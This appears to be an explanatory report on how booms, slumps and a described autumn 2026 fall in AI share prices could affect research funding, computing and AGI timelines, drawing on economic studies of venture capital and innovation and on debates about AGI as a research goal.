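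### Start-ups in booms and slumps

Many companies funded in a boom fail. This could be because investors back bad companies, as many people believe, or because they back risky ones, a possibility that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) raise in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*. The companies that succeed should have small successes if investors backed bad companies and large ones if they backed risky companies.

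"Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation" (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) covers 12,285 American start-ups that got their first early-stage investment between 1985 and 2004. A start-up first funded in a busy quarter for investment (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, against 20% for one first funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th). But among companies that reached the stock market, those from busy quarters were worth $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. One would expect this pattern if the companies funded in busy quarters were riskier.

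Busy quarters might be times when risky new technologies appear and attract money. To rule this out, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amounts that leveraged-buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier. These funds buy established, profitable businesses, so their fundraising should not depend on what start-ups are inventing. But pension funds and university endowments often set a single budget for all private companies, so venture funds tend to raise more when buyout funds do. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the variation in venture funding predicted by buyout fundraising, the effects became larger. More money by itself seems to make investors choose riskier companies. The method would fail if general optimism raised both buyout fundraising and investors' later appetite for risk, which is hard to exclude.

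Much of the shift came from the same investors changing what they funded. Experienced investors had much bigger successes from investments made during booms, while inexperienced investors mostly had more failures.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf attribute this to financing risk, the danger that later investors will not fund the company. To use invented numbers, suppose each round of investment has a 95% chance of coming through in a boom and an 80% chance in a slump. For a company that needs one more round, the chance of getting all its money falls from 95% in the boom to 80% in the slump. For a company that needs five more, it falls from 77% to 33%. An investor who expects a slump therefore has a reason to avoid the company that needs five rounds, even if its idea is better.

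To study the effect of recessions, Howell and colleagues compare patents from venture-backed companies with all 2.68 million patents that American firms received between 1976 and 2017. In recessions, the number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% and the money invested in them by 39%, while the number of late-stage deals hardly changed. A patent from an early-stage company was about three times as likely as an ordinary patent to be among the most-cited 1% in normal times, but only about twice as likely in recessions. Early-stage companies' patents also drew on fewer fields and cited less academic science during recessions. Patents from late-stage companies showed no such decline.

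A recession is a poor natural experiment, because it reduces demand for new products as well as the supply of capital. Howell and colleagues have several reasons for thinking that capital was important:

- Companies that had raised money in the six months before a recession did not show the decline in quality. If ideas had become worse, the date of the last fundraising should not have mattered.
- Firms that patented in both booms and recessions did equally good work in each. The average fell because investors chose different companies.
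- Investors kept supporting early-stage companies they already owned, and the whole decline in early-stage deals fell on companies that were new to them.
- Biotechnology, which depends little on the business cycle, lost about as large a share of its deals as consumer goods did.

The start of the COVID-19 pandemic was closer to an outside shock. The number of early-stage deals per week fell by 34% over the following four months, and the sectors whose share prices fell most were not the ones that lost the most deals.

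The latest version of the paper by Howell and colleagues, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation*, traces the effect to early-stage companies in start-up hubs, where investors shift during downturns to less innovative firms that are closer to profitability. But the research measures the effects of recessions, not of collapses in venture funding. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, describes the causes of venture booms as related to the business cycle and the stock market but distinct from both. Investors could therefore abandon AI companies in a healthy economy, and the averages for past recessions might then be a poor guide to the effects.

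### Established companies in a slump

The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that recessions helped innovation. Manso, Balsmeier and Fleming (2019), in *Heterogeneous Innovation and the Antifragile Economy*, defend a version of his idea with a model in which a company chooses between a familiar method and a new one. The familiar method succeeds with probability $p$. The new method has a lower expected chance, $q$, but if it works the first time, the company raises its estimate to $q_S$, which is higher than $p$. Let $d$ be demand today, $d'$ demand if the economy changes state, $s$ the probability that it does not, and $\delta$ the weight the company gives to the future. Rearranged, their condition for trying the new method is

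$$p-q\ \le\ \delta\,q\,(q_S-p)\left[s+(1-s)\frac{d'}{d}\right]$$

The left side is what the company expects to lose by experimenting now, and the right side is what it expects to gain later. In a slump $d'$ is larger than $d$, which raises the right side. The company has fewer sales to lose today, so a failure would hurt it less. But a company that is short of cash cares less about the future, so its $\delta$ falls in a slump, which cancels part of the effect.

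To test this, Manso and colleagues use 1,893 listed American manufacturers between 1958 and 2008. They score how far a company has moved from its usual work by

$$X=1-\frac{\sum_k f_k\,g_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k f_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}}$$

where $f_k$ is the share of this year's patents in technology class $k$ and $g_k$ is the share over the previous five years. The score is 0 if the mix has not changed and 1 if every patent is in a class new to the company.

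Companies spent less on research and patented less when their industry's output fell, but their scores rose. The effect was stronger in industries that follow the business cycle closely and, as the model predicts, about twice as strong for companies with investment-grade credit ratings as for those with weaker ones. The abstract of the published article, *Heterogeneous Innovation over the Business Cycle* (2022), keeps the result about cyclical industries but does not mention credit or financial constraints.

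The effect is small for a fall in output of the size that recessions bring, although Manso and colleagues call it economically significant. They report the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in output, which in their data is a fivefold change. By their coefficients, a 10% fall in output raises the average score from 0.40 to only about 0.404. Research spending falls by nearly 4% at the same time. If the score roughly tracks the share of research in new areas, total exploratory research still falls by about 3%.

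### Why the findings on direction differ

The studies seem to disagree about whether hard times make research safer, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what fell and in how each study measured the direction of research.

| Study | What fell | Measure of direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babina and colleagues | Federal grants in one field | Basic or applied work, citations, ownership | Less basic and less open |
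| Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf | Venture investment | Spread between failures and successes | Safer companies |
| Howell and colleagues | The whole economy | Citations, originality, links to science | Less novel early-stage patents |
| Manso and colleagues | Demand for an industry's products | Patent classes new to the company | Slightly more exploration |

Manso and colleagues count work as exploratory if it is new to the company, even when competitors have done it for years. If a research laboratory gave up on AGI and began designing office software, its new work would count as exploratory. The other studies come closer to measuring whether the work was new or useful to the world.

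They also cover different companies. A listed manufacturer can pay for research out of its profits, so when demand is weak, its engineers have more time for research and it may still have the money to fund it. A start-up with no revenue doesn't gain engineering time this way, and it loses its investors. Both findings can be true at once, with new companies disappearing while old ones experiment a little more. The old ones may not make up the difference, because, according to *Growth Through Heterogeneous Innovations*, research into new product lines increases less with a company's size than research into existing ones does.

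### Which findings should carry over to AI

The conclusion about new start-ups is the safest to apply to AI. Early-stage deals fell by similar amounts across most industries, and there is no apparent reason to expect AI investors to behave differently. A new company with an unusual approach to AGI would be especially exposed, since it would have no existing investors to support it and would need many rounds of funding before it made a profit. If AGI requires an idea that current methods lack, as some critics of scaling believe, a downturn could delay it by bankrupting the company that would have found that idea, even if total spending on AI hardly changed, though it might equally bankrupt only companies whose ideas would never have worked.

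University groups fairly closely resemble the researchers in the grant study, where the effects came mainly from the hard sciences. A cut in public money for AI would probably mean less basic research and more work that companies own. However, the researchers in the study could replace part of their lost funding because companies were still willing to pay. If an AI crash hit corporate budgets at the same time, universities might do less research than the study implies but also hand less of it to companies. Babina and colleagues did not study a crash that spared public grants, which would be a different kind of shock.

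Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to classify. By age and size they are late-stage companies, and the number of late-stage deals barely fell during recessions. But the amount of money matters more to an AI developer, and the estimated fall in late-stage dollars was large but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Howell and colleagues also expect late-stage companies to be safer because they are more likely to have positive cash flow. AI developers still depend on outside investment, so in the most important respect they resemble young companies that need several more funding rounds. Those that had raised money just before a crash would have time to wait for investors to return.

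Google and Microsoft are closer to the companies with investment-grade ratings. *Heterogeneous Firms, Growth and the Long Shadows of Business Cycles* (Benedetti-Fasil, Impullitti and colleagues, 2024) finds that innovation at more productive firms depends less on the business cycle. Whether a downturn would make their AI research more adventurous probably depends on its cause. If customers bought less AI, some of the chips serving them could be used for experiments, much as weak demand frees engineers in a factory. If investors lost confidence while customers still wanted more, no chips would become free, and research might lose some. The manufacturers in the study faced only the first situation, and the data end in 2008.

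None of the studies measures computing, so they are a weak guide to the pace of AI progress and cannot test the link between computing and progress in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. In the grant study, total funding fell by 14% and publications by 15%, but this ratio should not be applied to AI spending, because the researchers' sources of money changed along with the amount and a count of papers does not measure capability. The lasting damage in universities also came partly from people leaving, whereas an AI company keeps its chips and can buy more when funding recovers.

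These studies are also hard to apply to frontier AI because it has so few leading developers. An average over 12,285 start-ups is a much better guide to the next thousand start-ups than to three or four companies. Frontier research could hold up far better than average if one of those companies protected its research budget through a crash, or if a rich government stepped in. Frontier research could also do much worse than average if the company furthest ahead ran out of money.

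## The market fall of autumn 2026

Shares in AI companies and their suppliers fell sharply between early October and early December 2026, and lenders began charging some of these companies much more. The largest companies still kept increasing their spending on data centres and chips. A fall in share prices may eventually reduce that spending, but it is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### The scale of the spending

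Much of the computing that AI developers use belongs to hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest reported quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). *Is Compute the New Oil?* (Westenberg, 2026) puts planned 2026 spending by Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta at more than $700 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion, according to *Hyperscaler Aktien* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

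Of the five companies, only Microsoft still covered its capital expenditure with money from its operations in the third quarter of 2026, with $18.6 billion left over. Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?* reports that free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, was negative at Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. Amazon's shortfall was nearly $35 billion.

The hyperscalers have also committed to spending much more, including $825 billion by Meta and over $1 trillion by Alphabet, according to Singh. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026) reports an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that the five companies had about $2.8 trillion of commitments in mid-2026 that mostly do not count as debt. About $1 trillion of that was for data-centre leases that had not yet begun. Such contracts make a sudden drop in spending less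 likely, because a company that changes its mind may still have to pay. They also leave less money for everything else if revenue is lower than expected.

### From the record close to early December

The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, closed at a record high on 6 October. Chip shares had peaked in June, and a rise in US interest rates in late summer had worried investors in companies that borrow to build.

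The table shows the fall from that point on. The October figures come from Singh, those for 5 November from Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and those for 20 November from the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard (2026). The figures for 25 November come from the broadcaster CNA (2026), and those for 4 December from Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*.

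| Date | Movement | Causes that reporters and analysts gave |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October | Nasdaq-100 falls 3.5%, taking its loss for October to 6.7% | Negative cash flow at Alphabet and Amazon |
| 5 November | Nasdaq Composite falls 5.5% and ends 11.9% below its record | Midterm elections and votes against data centres |
| 20 November | Nasdaq Composite falls 5.28%, losing the last of its gains for 2026 | AI spending, the elections, turmoil at Nvidia |
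| 25 November (during trading) | Nasdaq-100 is briefly 20% below its record | Debt, new tariffs, rising inflation |
| 4 December | Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each fall about 8% | Nvidia's late accounts, OpenAI's flat revenue |

Chip shares fell furthest. During trading on 25 November, the main index of chip companies was more than 43% below its June peak. In the worst week, which ended on 20 November, the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to the Indian newspaper Mint (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in a scandal linked to alleged chip smuggling to China. Nvidia rehired him on 23 November, and its shares rallied, but the gains soon faded, as Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports.

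Lenders became nervous too, especially about neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, one of the largest neoclouds, rose from about 15% in mid-October to almost 18% on 25 November. Investors can insure a company's debt with a credit default swap, whose price rises when they think default is more likely. Insuring $10 million of Alphabet's debt for five years cost about $84,000 a year at the end of October. The same cover for CoreWeave cost about $953,000 a year in mid-October. By 25 November, both prices had reached record highs.

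The investor Chamath Palihapitiya turned CoreWeave's price into a chance of default, as 鲍, in *AI泡沫破了吗？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, recounts. If $s$ is the yearly cost of insurance as a share of the debt, and $R$ is the share that lenders would recover after a default, the chance of default within five years is roughly

$$P=1-e^{-5s/(1-R)}$$

With $s=0.0953$ and the usual assumption that $R=0.4$, this gives 55%, which matches his figure. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also want to be paid for taking the risk.

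Anthropic went public during the market fall, at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, the most ever, and a private share sale raised another $26 billion. The price fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November, but by 3 December it was about $120, 45% above the offer price. It rose another 4% the next day while chip shares were falling.

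### OpenAI's disputed revenue

On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. The report, reprinted in Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), cited unnamed sources who said the figure had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal target. They mostly blamed the weak reception of the company's newest model, GPT-6.2.

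This conflicts with an Axios report of 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, which also cited unnamed sources. In November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, publicly put the figure at close to $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, on 30 September. Revenue cannot have dropped by $20 billion a year overnight, so either one figure is wrong or the two measure different things. The gap between the reports is therefore not evidence that OpenAI's revenue fell by almost 30% rather than just stopped growing.

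OpenAI calculates its run rate by adding the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the result depends on which period it projects from. To use invented numbers, if subscriptions bring in $25 billion a year and customers spend $0.5 billion on usage in a normal week, the run rate is $51 billion. If they spend $0.85 billion in a busy week after a popular launch, it is $69 billion. OpenAI's sales did surge after it released GPT-6 in September, but the company would not explain how it calculates the figure when Fortune asked, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

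Friar's figure deserves more weight because she gave it under her own name, and a company raising money has no obvious reason to understate its sales. By that figure, OpenAI's revenue has stalled for two months, which is disappointing for a company that expected rapid growth but isn't a collapse. NDTV Profit cautions that slower growth at one large customer doesn't necessarily mean fewer chip orders across the industry.

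### What had fallen and what had not

By early December, share and bond prices had fallen. OpenAI had cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and accepted a lower valuation, $1.25 trillion. Capital expenditure had not fallen, and forecasters still expected it to grow in 2027.

| Forecaster | Published or reported | Companies covered | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
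| S&P | 27 August | Six, including Oracle and SpaceX | not given | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | Mid-October | Nine, including four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Dan Ives, analyst | 5 November | Large technology companies | not given | over $1 trillion |
| Moody's | 2 December | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $800 billion | over $1 trillion |

These forecasts come from 新浪网's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026), Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026), and Key4biz. They cover different companies, so the lower totals in the later rows do not show that anyone cut a forecast. But Ives now expects growth in spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029.

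Before most of the fall, TrendForce was already forecasting that growth in the nine companies' spending would slow from 106% in 2026 to 60% in 2027. Even so, they would spend more in 2027 than in 2025 and 2026 combined, so their stock of computing would keep growing quickly.

In November, 52% of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months, according to a Bank of America survey cited by PYMNTS. Only 16% wanted companies to spend more. HSBC was less worried and expected the hyperscalers' sales to grow faster than their capital expenditure in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Cloud Revenue Expected to Outpace Capex Growth in 2027 Says HSBC Report*.

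Westenberg reports that Amazon raised its price for reserving an H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022, from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October. Old chips normally get cheaper, so a 15% rise suggests that customers still wanted more computing than they could get. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets, but that survey ended in July, before the fall, so it is much weaker evidence about what they will do now.

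Several companies did cancel computing contracts, but for reasons other than a shortage of money:

- In October, Microsoft left a British data centre that the neocloud Nscale had planned to fill with 23,040 Nvidia chips, because the grid could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Nscale's other contracts with Microsoft stand, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*.
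- In November, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reportedly gave up a $150 million deal to rent chips in Indonesia after the United States restricted such rentals, as The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) describes.
- DayOne, a Singaporean data-centre company, is ending contracts with a tenant that the United States blacklisted over alleged chip smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026).

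None of these figures shows whether any laboratory has cut its research budget or research staff. Capital expenditure is a poor guide to such cuts, because a company can finish every planned data centre and still move chips from research to paying customers.

The technology did not visibly stall while the shares were falling. In *AI #196*, his newsletter of 26 November, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's Claude and a mathematician, Levent Alpoge, with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. But researchers had trained the models behind such results before the fall, so these results cannot show how the fall will affect later ones.

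### Brakes other than finance

Some of what frightened investors could slow AI even if money remained plentiful. In the elections of 3 November, voters backed candidates and ballot measures that aimed to restrict data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States is expected to add in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Ives put the loss at 10% or more of the 800 to 1,000 AI data centres planned in the United States, with longer delays for up to another 20%. Both estimates are guesses made within two days of the vote.

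Opposition was holding up data centre projects well before the election. KXXV's *Proposed Provident data center pulls out of Hillsboro deal* (2026) cites a count of at least 75 projects that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. The Hillsboro developer left the Texas site in August without giving a reason, and a local official mentioned uncertainty about data centres across the state. It's often hard to tell whether a company has left because of politics, electricity supply or money.

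Companies can respond by building elsewhere. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said after the vote that every hyperscaler was considering sites outside the United States. However, Moody's reports that a grid connection can take up to ten years in some European hubs, and that manufacturers have already sold almost all the AI memory they will make in 2027 and 2028.

AI laboratories may also slow down deliberately. On the day of the flotation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He argued in a September essay for slowing the whole industry. The money from the flotation makes his promise easier to keep, but Anthropic now also has public shareholders who may lose patience.

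Blocking a data centre reduces the computing available two or three years later, while a safety pause stops training on existing chips. If either slowed progress in 2027, a forecaster who looked only at the trend and share prices might wrongly blame the crash.

### Which companies are exposed

The hyperscalers are the safest. Moody's thinks most of them can take on more debt, though it warns that higher borrowing costs might eventually restrain spending. S&P does not expect the six companies it follows to return to positive free operating cash flow until 2029, so they will depend on lenders for several years. Their older businesses could also weaken if an AI bubble burst. The economist Krugman thinks this would almost certainly cause a recession, in which case companies might spend less on advertising on Google and shoppers might spend less at Amazon.

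OpenAI is much more exposed because it needs outside capital. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash this year, according to a report that Forlini cites, and had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. At this year's rate, that would last almost three years. But OpenAI has also signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly from 2027 to 2030, this would cost about $188 billion a year, almost four times its current run rate. OpenAI can survive a bad year but cannot carry out its plans unless its revenue grows enormously or investors keep paying.

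Anthropic is in a stronger position. It reported revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). It has also just raised more than $100 billion, a far larger cushion than recently funded start-ups had in the recessions Howell and colleagues studied. Even so, it has told investors that it may need to borrow.

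Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are the most fragile. According to 鲍, CoreWeave signs a long fixed-price contract with a customer such as Microsoft, buys Nvidia chips to fulfil it, puts both into a separate company, and borrows against them. The contract fixes CoreWeave's income, but its borrowing costs can rise. Palihapitiya said in October that CoreWeave had about $35 billion of debt and needed to raise another $35 billion for contracts it had already signed. Another investor, David Sacks, was less worried, because CoreWeave says a typical contract lasts five years and pays for its chips in two and a half.

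If a neocloud went bankrupt, its lenders would probably sell its chips or keep renting them out, so the computing capacity would survive under new owners. The bankruptcy would harm AI research by leaving planned data centres unbuilt and developers without the capacity they had counted on.

Start-ups that buy computing could gain or lose from a downturn. At an AI conference in November, founders and investors talked mostly about the cost of computing, and 80% of those polled thought the industry was in a bubble, according to the newsletter Newcomer. If the bubble bursts, these start-ups will find it harder to raise money, but computing, their largest expense, may also become cheaper.

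In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) makes the optimistic case that investors have lost faith in the spending boom rather than in AI, and that they were wrong to treat the two as the same. He reports that AI has recently become very good at hardware engineering and can design chips. He says he sees such data six months to a year before it reaches the market, though as an investor in start-ups he also benefits when they look promising. His distinction works well for a company that rents a little computing to build a product, but less well for AGI, because the laboratories trying to build it depend on the spending he considers unsustainable.

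### State support and the argument about China

Governments might step in if a crash threatened the leading companies. Mowshowitz says President Trump intervened to get Huang reinstated after the large drop in the market. That intervention cost the public nothing, but replacing lost investment would be much harder. Covering a tenth of what the five hyperscalers spend would take about $92 billion a year. Congress may also hesitate to subsidise data centres just after voters turned against them.

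Defence contracts are a more likely form of help. Chatham House, a London think tank, expected in *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) that American AI companies would turn to military and security work after a crash, because government money is more reliable. It noted that the Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Such work could keep a laboratory in business, though it might draw researchers away from general systems toward particular military uses.

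Chatham House also argued that China would gain. Chinese AI has a wider mix of funding, including state investment and subsidies, and its developers have favoured smaller, cheaper models that anyone can download. If American companies limited themselves to government work and rich customers, Chinese ones could take much of the remaining market, particularly in poorer countries.

The argument is plausible for market share but weaker for AGI, because a country can sell cheap, useful models all over the world without the computing power to build the most advanced ones. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price of its Indonesian deal upfront, when 15% is typical, which suggests that it lacked chips rather than money. A crash would make chips easier to buy, but American export rules would still apply. The think tank's premise also included the claim, made in December 2025, that language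 models were reaching a plateau, but they have improved a great deal since.

### Investment as a cause of progress

Investment matters to AGI forecasts because it causes progress by paying for computing and researchers. It may also be a sign of progress to come, since it depends on what investors expect.

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, argues in 凤凰网's *知名风投a16z：过去75年的“创新方法论”，AI已经彻底改写* (2026) that capital now limits the industry more than engineering does. Twenty years ago, he says, a start-up with ten people could not have spent $1 billion usefully, but today a team of 20 can. According to 董 in *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”*, he estimates that training a leading model costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

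In that second conversation, however, Casado and his colleagues also say that buyers have booked key components until 2028. If so, money cannot be the only limit. For the industry as a whole, the new computing that companies can buy in a year is roughly

$$\min\left(\frac{M}{p},\,S\right)$$

where $M$ is the money available, $p$ is the price of a unit of computing, and $S$ is the amount that manufacturers can supply. While chips are scarce, a moderate fall in $M$ mostly lowers prices and shortens queues, and the industry ends up with nearly as much computing as before. A deeper fall would reduce computing directly. Even a moderate one could do so after some years, because chipmakers that earn less would build fewer factories.

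An individual laboratory does not have this protection. If OpenAI could not pay for its chips, another company would buy them, and the total computing power available would hardly change. Any delay to AGI would then depend on how well the new owner used the chips. The a16z partners had a reason to stress the shortage, since they were announcing a fund that invests in AI infrastructure, but the rise in rental prices supports their claim.

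### Share prices as evidence about AGI timelines

Suppose that a company would earn a profit $\Pi$ in $t$ years if AGI had arrived by then. Let $q$ be the chance that it has, $k$ the share of the profit that the company's owners keep, and $r$ the yearly return that investors demand. The part of the company's value that depends on AGI is then

$$V=\frac{q\,k\,\Pi}{(1+r)^t}$$

Only $q$ concerns timelines. If investors halve their estimate of $k$ because they expect regulation or tougher competition, the value falls by as much as it would if they thought AGI half as likely. A higher $r$ also lowers the value. When the profit is ten years away, raising $r$ from 10% to 12% cuts its value by about 16%, even if investors' views on AI stay the same.

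Most of the news behind the autumn fall concerned $k$ and $r$. Investors were reacting to elections, debt, interest rates, weak cash flow and a scandal at Nvidia. The main exception was the reception of GPT-6.2, which gave them a reason to doubt how fast one laboratory, OpenAI, was improving. But OpenAI's customers could have switched to Anthropic or Google, whose latest model sold well.

Expectations about AGI could also affect share prices through interest rates. People who expect AGI to make them rich soon have less reason to save, and companies that expect it want to borrow more. Both would push interest rates up, and higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits. Some shares could therefore fall because investors had come to expect AGI sooner. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, when inflation was also rising, but the possibility makes it uncertain whether a fall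 in share prices means that investors expect AGI earlier or later than before.

Comparing companies is more informative than using an index. If investors had given up on powerful AI, Anthropic should have been among the biggest losers, since it has no other business. But on 3 December its shares were well above their offer price, while chip companies and neoclouds had lost a large part of their value. This fits Cahn's view that investors had turned against the building boom rather than AI itself.

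The evidence is thin, though. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only two weeks, and eight days earlier they were below the offer price. Most of its existing shareholders could not yet sell, which may have kept the price up. Some of the gain may also have come from OpenAI's troubles, which would help Anthropic without bringing AGI any closer. A forecaster who thought in September that AGI would arrive around 2030 has little reason to change that date because of share prices alone. An actual fall in spending on research computing would be a better reason. The model by Whitfill and colleagues estimates the likely effect of such a fall.

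### Forecasts that influence their own outcome

Forecasts of AGI help to raise the money that makes AGI more likely. Chatham House says that some of the investment and the trillion-dollar valuations rest on the premise that AI will keep improving exponentially. If enough investors accept the premise, developers can buy more chips, their models improve, and the forecast looks well founded. If investors lose confidence, developers can buy fewer chips, their models improve more slowly, and the forecast looks less well founded.

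How much this matters depends on how strongly funding reacts. Suppose that whenever investors expect AGI one year later than before, they cut funding by enough to delay it by a further $m$ years. A technical setback that would delay AGI by $d$ years on its own then causes a total delay of

$$d\,(1+m+m^2+\dots)=\frac{d}{1-m}$$

as long as $m$ is below 1. If $m$ is 0.25, a one-year setback becomes 16 months. If $m$ is 0.5, it becomes two years. If $m$ is 1 or more, each cut leads to another at least as large, and the decline continues until something outside the loop stops it, such as revenue from customers or support from a government.

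Nobody has measured $m$. The hyperscalers' long contracts and the shortage of chips should keep it low for the next year or two. It is probably higher for OpenAI, where the loop operated on a small scale this autumn. OpenAI released a model that customers didn't like much, its revenue stopped growing, and it had to settle for a smaller funding round. If AGI depends more on a new idea than on chips, $m$ may be close to zero.

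A forecast of early AGI could also help to delay it, if companies and governments act on the warning. Amodei wants to slow down because he expects very powerful systems soon, and he argued in his September essay that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. The votes against data centres are a less clear example. The resident KXXV interviewed in Texas was worried about farmland and her water and electricity bills, not about AGI.

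## How the goal and the money shape what researchers work on

Language models became the largest topic at leading AI conferences in 2024, and companies that say they are building AGI have paid for much of the work behind these models. Some researchers think that the goal and the money have narrowed the field, though the evidence is better for the effect of money. A funding downturn might free people and chips for other ideas, but at first it would more likely leave fewer companies deciding what to try.

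### The case against AGI as a goal

In February 2025, 16 researchers from universities, nonprofits and companies including Google argued that the field should stop aiming for AGI (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025). They describe six "traps" that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

| Trap | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one term for different goals | Media stories about AGI that never define it |
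| Supercharging bad science | Vague goals lead to claims nobody can refute | Tests of "language understanding" that may measure something else |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Political and ethical choices look technical | Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals win | Chasing record benchmark scores |
| Generality debt | Developers put off deciding what a system is for | A system for "any environment", which has no normal conditions to test it in |
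| Normalised exclusion | Few people get to choose the goals | Universities that lack the computing to compete |

The goal lottery bears most directly on what researchers work on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the long neglect of neural networks as an example. They also doubt that Chollet's ARC tests do more good than harm. The tests are partly meant to broaden research, but laboratories may simply compete for the top score. OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 only partly supports this concern, because the settings that tripled its score help a model keep track of its own reasoning, which is also useful outside the games.

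They want researchers to pursue many specific goals instead of AGI, use many methods, spread computing power more evenly among them, and give other disciplines and affected communities a say. If the field still wants one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, so it fits poorly with their demand for specific goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that a better definition of AGI would avoid the traps, though they concede that they cannot rule it out. They credit the Google DeepMind levels with avoiding some of the confusion, but think the word now attracts too much hype for any definition to fix. They also think that people who want AGI as a goal usually want a single vision for the whole field, which leaves little room for variety.

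They rely on examples and do not measure how much harm the goal itself does. Neural networks went out of fashion when hardly anyone used the term AGI, and researchers in many fields chase benchmark records, so dropping the goal might leave most of the traps in place. They also want computing power shared out, but most of it belongs to companies rather than the research community. Those companies would still have commercial reasons to train large models even if they stopped mentioning AGI.

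### Specialised systems and the reply from general methods

Goldfeder and colleagues would keep a single goal but change it to Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns a new skill, and they expect the result to be a collection of specialized systems. For example, they think different AIs should fold proteins and laundry.

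Goldfeder and colleagues' main argument is that resources are limited, so a system that spends all its capacity on proteins should do better on them than one that also has to handle laundry. They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every problem. The theorem is weaker support than it seems, because it covers all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, while the problems people care about share a lot of structure. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, and harm performance when the tasks compete for capacity.

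They also argue that "homogeneity kills research". Most leading systems generate text one piece at a time, and LeCun, who is one of the paper's four authors, has long argued that errors in such systems accumulate. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, the chance that $n$ steps are all correct is

$$P=(1-e)^n$$

With an error rate of one in a thousand, the formula gives a 37% chance of a correct answer after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. But it assumes that a single error ruins the whole answer. A system that notices and corrects its mistakes can do much better, and the growth of METR's time horizon suggests that current models often do this.

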